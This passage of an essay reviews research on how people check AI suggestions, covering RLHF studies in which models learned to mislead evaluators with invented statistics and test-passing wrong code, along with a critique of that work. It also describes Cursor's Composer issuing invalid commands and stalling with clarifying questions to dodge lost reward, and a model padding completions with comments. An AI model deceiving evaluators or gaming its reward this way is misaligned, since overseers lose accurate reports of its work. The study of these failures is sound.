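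The acceptance formula shows how strong this pull is. Replacing a flawed suggestion with a sound one raises its chance of acceptance from 1 − *c* to 1 − *r*, an increase of *c* − *r*. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the increase was 16 percentage points for students who only clicked and 45 for those who gave reasons. Training a model on the second group's decisions would therefore reward correctness almost three times as strongly. If reviewers rejected flawed and sound suggestions equally often, training on their decisions would not reward correctness at all.

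Poor review can therefore let an error into the text and then reward the model for making it. Similarly, when annotators copy a machine's proposed labels, those labels may go into the next model's training data.

### Models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could have this effect on people. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. The judgements are usually ratings rather than clicks on a suggestion, but they can go wrong for the same reason.

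In one task, a small model (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument.

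In the other task, a programming model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. In a pilot, people had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated human reviewers by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| | Question answering, specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
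|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Catch rate before training | 59.0% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Catch rate after training | 34.9% | 29.8% | 52.1% |
| Wrong judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the answers after the model was trained, but hardly more of the answers were correct. With the specific reward, readers did worse after training than chance, which was 50% because there were only two answers to choose from. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group had become lazier.

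Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. Before training, the programming model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass every test, and they were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on the tests even more.

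The researchers also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This is the obvious remedy, but it requires someone to know the right answers.

#### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, wasn't given the passage at all, so it couldn't check whether they were correct. As a result, the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly.

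Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of being right. The original paper's first author told them that people also have limited information when they evaluate outputs in practice, but they reply that the paper doesn't mention these limits.

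The critique by Chandna and colleagues greatly weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models. It doesn't overturn the human results, because they didn't repeat the human evaluation, in which people did approve more wrong answers from the models they were shown. They also didn't retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had cut about a third of its prompts short too. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learned from users.

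The two results fit together quite well. A judge without the passage accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates, so training improves whatever else affects its score, such as confidence or style, whereas a judge with the passage rewards correct answers. Much therefore depends on whether users of accept-or-reject tools check the source. Someone who approves a summary without opening the report it summarises is in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the passage.

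### The case for using acceptance anyway

Acceptance data is plentiful, and it comes from people doing their own work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a company can simulate a programmer's computer well, but not the programmer. A hired evaluator wouldn't know that the project is a prototype, or that the writer wants to sound apologetic, so the user's own decision may be the best evidence on matters of taste and intention.

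An acceptance rate is also a better measure of quality when combined with what happens afterwards. Cursor checks whether edits made by its programming agent, Composer, stay in the project and whether users then send a dissatisfied message. In one test, training on such responses made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and dissatisfied messages 3.13% less common. These gains are small, but a later complaint gives the company information that the user's first click didn't.

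Adding signals doesn't stop a model from exploiting them. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue more invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never counted against it. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. An early version of GitHub's training favoured longer completions, and the model padded them with comments.

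Cursor believes that real users make such tricks easier to find, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is convincing for the tricks it describes, since users notice when an agent stops editing, and Cursor noticed the falling number of edits. But a model that got better at making wrong code look right would appear to be an improvement on the company's charts, because it would raise acceptance and persistence and reduce complaints, at least until something broke.

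The best protection is to include a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. In programming, this can be a set of tests, as long as the agent didn't base both the tests and the code on the same misunderstanding. For next edit suggestions, GitHub instead has a large model grade the edits against written criteria, and uses acceptance only to compare finished models. The grader can also make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as a hurried programmer.

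Writing offers fewer signals of this kind. An email can't fail a test, and people stop editing it once they send it, so all the text in it at that point counts as retained. If the café owner realises a week later that the council has filed her letter with the objections, she will write a second letter to correct the first, but her email program won't link the two.

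## Which changes to the interface help people catch errors

An email program rarely receives feedback that a sentence it suggested was wrong, so the writer has to catch the error before she sends the message. Designers have tried to help by making her think first, showing reasons or sources for the suggestion, removing the accept button, and running an automatic check before she reads the suggestion. Each of these changes takes someone's time or adds expense.

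### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing": designs that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three times out of four.

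Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the others, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
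|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, where the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, where the advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 36% to 52%, although about half of those who rejected it then picked another wrong ingredient. The share of correct advice they rejected also seems to have risen, from about 28% to 33%. Review with forcing therefore cut the odds that accepted advice was wrong by about 28%, compared with 11% for review without forcing. However, the overall score barely changed, and people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong.

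The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so making people wait may help about as much as making them answer first. A wait is easy to build, but 30 seconds for each of 40 suggestions would add 20 minutes to a report.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could pick the one that lets the most errors through. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, it raised the first group's score on wrong-advice questions from 2% to 11%. The second group's score rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

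### Doctors who judged first

A more recent trial in medicine found no benefit from having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

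The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its answers to get steadily worse, from 90% right in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording, which gave them another clue that something had broken.

Every AI answer in the last set was wrong and there were only two options, so each correct answer from a participant meant they had caught an error. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of the errors, and those who judged first caught 52%. With 24 people in each group, the gap in this one set could be chance, although the groups' results did differ significantly across the four sets. The trial doesn't support judging first, but it isn't firm evidence that judging first does harm.

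Participants also rejected a lot of good advice. In the first set they were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the AI, which made only one error. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on whether they caught that error. The group that judged first also had to make 80 classifications instead of 40.

A doctor who has reached the right answer may still have good reason to give it up when an AI disagrees. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI should be right in about six out of seven disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible as long as the 96% figure is true.

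Judging before seeing the AI's answer should help a doctor notice that the AI is unreliable. A doctor with that accuracy would disagree with the AI on about a quarter of the first set and four fifths of the last. But participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that judged first, the accuracy of participants' initial answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked whether anything had changed.

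Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice such a failure, because they can monitor many cases at once. This suggests another reason to have doctors record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. If the software stores each doctor's first answer, a hospital can see disagreement with the AI rising across all its doctors, even if each of them blames a bad day.

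### Why reasons helped the students

Students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues caught more flaws when they had to write reasons. The doctors who judged first also had to stop and think, but they did no better. The experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation for the different results is a guess.

The most likely explanation is that the students had to write about the suggestion. I infer this from the tasks themselves, not from either result alone.

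The doctors only had to pick one of two labels and rate their confidence, and nobody asked them why the AI might be wrong. When its answer appeared, they had no argument against it.

Other explanations are possible. Some of the flaws in the suggestions shown to students were visible to anyone who read closely, whereas a doctor may remain unsure about a faint heart murmur even after replaying it many times. The students saw an on-screen note that AI makes mistakes, while the doctors saw a figure of 96%. The students also saw flawed suggestions from the start, while the doctors began with an AI that was nearly always right.

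An experiment on writing supports the idea that the choice of question matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Others had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. People thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what users like.

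However, *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. That makes two failures in clinical judgement, where the evidence is often ambiguous. Forcing may work better when people can find the mistake by thinking harder.

Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons spent about three minutes longer on the eight suggestions, and requiring reasons led the average student to catch about one more flaw. If only 5% of suggestions were flawed and the same rates held, each additional catch would take about half an hour. That time is worth spending to catch an error that would take ten hours to fix, but not to catch a clumsy phrase.

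Longer reasons take even more work to write. Tao and colleagues mention reports that instructors in Australia require students to justify each decision about AI output in 50 to 75 words. For eight suggestions, a student would write 400 to 600 words, which is more than the average proposal in the experiment (359 words).

### Explanations

The software can also give reasons for its suggestions, instead of asking the reviewer for reasons. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience were asked to accept or reject nine real changes to a public Python project. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each one. Everyone saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with written comments as well, and three with comments plus detailed explanations attached to highlighted code.

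| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

The AI's recommendation always matched the project's own decision. If that decision is the right answer, the first row gives the false rejection rates: 33%, 11% and 23%. The experiment can't measure a catch rate, because it included no wrong advice. Comments may have helped people recognise good advice, or made any advice more persuasive.

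The drop from 89% to 77% is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to question, and every response that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from that condition. But the difference wasn't significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and a fault in the random assignment paired some code changes with some conditions more often than others. One participant noticed that an explanation seemed to contradict its recommendation and overruled the AI, but the recommendation matched the project's own decision.

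People probably didn't read all of the explanations either. The comments averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473. Reading both at 240 words a minute would take over three minutes, not counting time spent on the code, but the average decision took less than that. The time differences may not have been significant because people skipped the longer explanations.

According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and across five studies with 731 participants they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, if an AI says that a contract expires in March, a link to the clause with the date lets the reader check in a few seconds, whereas a paragraph arguing for the date gives her more to read and she still has to find the contract.

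### Sources and highlighting

Showing a source beside each claim should help reviewers catch more errors than showing an argument for it. In Lijo's example of a brief with nine figures, a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. If the relevant line of the filing appeared next to each figure and comparing the two took 20 seconds, the full check would take three minutes. It would then be worthwhile if more than 0.5% of briefs contained an error, which would give a reviewer who had sensibly been skipping the check a reason to do it.

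This calculation assumes the source is the right one. If a draft says that a company's revenue rose 12% and the line beside it says that revenue *in North America* rose 12%, a hurried reader may see that the numbers match and miss the difference. The software should also copy the line directly from the document, because a quotation that the model writes from memory may be invented too. Showing a source beside each claim can't show reviewers what the draft should have included but left out.

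None of the experiments in this section showed people sources beside written claims that contained planted errors. The closest is a study of X-rays, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Physicians were most accurate when advice labelled as coming from an AI included marks on the image, and those who weren't specialists in the task benefited most. But all of the advice was correct, so the marks may simply have made physicians more willing to follow it.

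Highlighting directs the reader's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. This saves time, but she may assume the unmarked passages are correct. Suppose she catches 35% of the errors in a draft without highlighting. With highlighting, she catches 80% of the errors in marked passages but only 20% of the others. She then catches more errors overall only if more than a quarter of them are in marked passages. The lower catch rate in unmarked passages is plausible because the breast-screening readers Sánchez described found far fewer cancers when the AI failed to flag them.

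Highlights based on the model's confidence won't mark errors the model makes confidently, which could include an invented reference. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Their results were not statistically significantly better than those of participants who saw only an explanation.

### Taking away the accept button

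Designers can also have the tool offer suggestions that nobody would accept unchanged. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, built an editor in which 27 creative writers could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for two kinds of help with a short story. One was an ordinary continuation. The other strung together four unrelated ideas, such as a plot turn and a detail of the setting, so that writers had to choose among them and rework what they kept.

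Writers kept 60% of the words in ordinary continuations and 16% of those in the strings of ideas, and they made nearly twice as many edits to the strings of ideas (795 compared with 444). Some of this follows from the design, because a writer who picks one idea out of four and copies it unchanged has already discarded about three quarters of the words. Suggestions can also be too awkward to use. The researchers first tried long sentences without punctuation or capitals, but people in the pilot found them too hard to read.

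Zhou and Sterman wanted to help writers express themselves, and short stories don't have to be factually accurate. Their method might do little for factual writing, because a writer can reword a sentence and keep its error. For example, if the year is wrong in "the bridge reopened in 2019", it is still wrong in "traffic has been crossing the bridge again since 2019". The people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed similarly reworded suggested arguments but kept their substance.

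Another option is to limit how much machine text a person can leave unedited. Wikipedia's Content Translation tool measures how much of a machine translation the editor has changed, and can warn her or block publication if she has changed too little. This can stop someone from publishing an unedited translation. But if she has to change a tenth of a 500-word article and picks the 50 words at random, she has only a 10% chance of changing any given wrong word. She is as likely to change a right word as a wrong one, so her edits won't make the article more accurate. If the translation was already good, the rule makes her change correct text, and she may add mistakes.

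A limit of this kind therefore works best when it prompts people to check the original. A translator has the source text and can use the required edits to fix real problems, but someone editing a report without the sources can satisfy the rule by replacing "however" with "but."

### Choosing sentences, then reading the whole

An interface can also let writers review both individual sentences and the whole message. The phone email tool in *Content-Driven Local Response* does this by following its sentence suggestions with an optional second pass over the full message. If the AI rewrites the message during that pass, it may alter sentences the writer has already checked. For example, "I can probably come on Thursday" might become "I'll see you on Thursday." The software should therefore mark what has changed. In a 200-word reply with 15 changed words, the writer could read the changes in about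 four seconds, compared with 50 seconds for the whole message.

If a reviewer reads only the marked words, she is checking the message in small pieces, and no mark will show her where an answer is missing. It might be better to show her the clean message beside the one she is answering, and then the changes. This would take about a minute, which is reasonable for a letter to a client but probably too long for a one-line reply.

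For longer work, the software can let people review its steps and assumptions before it writes the full text. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which breaking a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made people better at verifying and steering the result. For example, an analyst might check the assumption that a sales figure excludes refunds before the AI uses it in 30 sentences. If the assumption is wrong, she can spot it and correct it once, without searching the finished report for everything that depends on it.

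There is a good argument for these designs, but it is based on what people can see at each stage, not on measurements of how many errors they catch. The extra stage could also make people read the sentences less carefully because they expect to check everything at the end.

### Checking before a person reads

Software can also look for errors before the reviewer starts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some of the errors were altered statements. Others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. These are some of the results:

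| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All systems together | 93 | – | – |

Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better. Litvak used a language model to judge whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of those judgements by hand.

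The test didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about seven comments for every planted error it caught, and the others may have been false alarms or real faults in the original papers. A reviewer who took a minute over each comment would need about 51 minutes per paper to deal with seven planted errors. Pooling the comments from several runs adds to this work. The 11 runs that Litvak lists produced 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, though many must overlap. A reviewer has to accept or reject each one, and people tend to pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them.

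#### Why the second check has to differ from the first

An error escapes two checks only if both miss it:

share of errors that escape = *m* × *n*

where *m* is the share that the software misses and *n* is the share *of those* that the reviewer also misses. Suppose the software catches 71% and a reviewer working alone catches 35%, and she acts on every correct warning. The result depends on which errors she catches:

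- If she finds only errors that the software has already found, *n* is 100% and 29% of the errors escape.
- If her misses are unrelated to the software's, *n* is 65% and about 19% escape.
- If she is good at exactly what the software misses, *n* could be zero and none escape.

Her own catch rate is 35% in all three cases, but she adds anything from nothing to everything that was missing.

In Litvak's results, the models' misses partly overlapped. Together, the 11 listed runs found 93 errors, far more than the best single run, because different models miss different errors. But all 11 runs missed the same seven errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would together have missed almost none, so some errors are hard for every model. Running the same model again found no additional errors. Asking the model that wrote a draft to check it may therefore add little, since it is likely to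 miss the same things again.

A simple program can be a better second check than another model. Software that looked up each citation in a database of cases would have flagged the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* as missing, however convincing they sounded. This check wouldn't catch a filing that misdescribes a real case, but a lawyer could catch that by reading the decision.

Checking a draft with software first can also change how well the human reviewer catches errors. If 5% of the claims in a draft are wrong and the software removes 71% of the errors, about 1.5% of the remaining claims will be wrong, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The reviewer may also relax because she knows the software has already checked the draft. If she dismisses 30% of its correct warnings and catches only 10% of the errors it missed, the two together catch about 53% of the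 errors, fewer than the 71% the software found by itself.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged it. People have trouble with omissions too, so a human reviewer may not make up for this weakness. A fixed list of questions might, because a question like "Does the paper say whether it reports every measure?" prompts a check for the statement even when it is missing.
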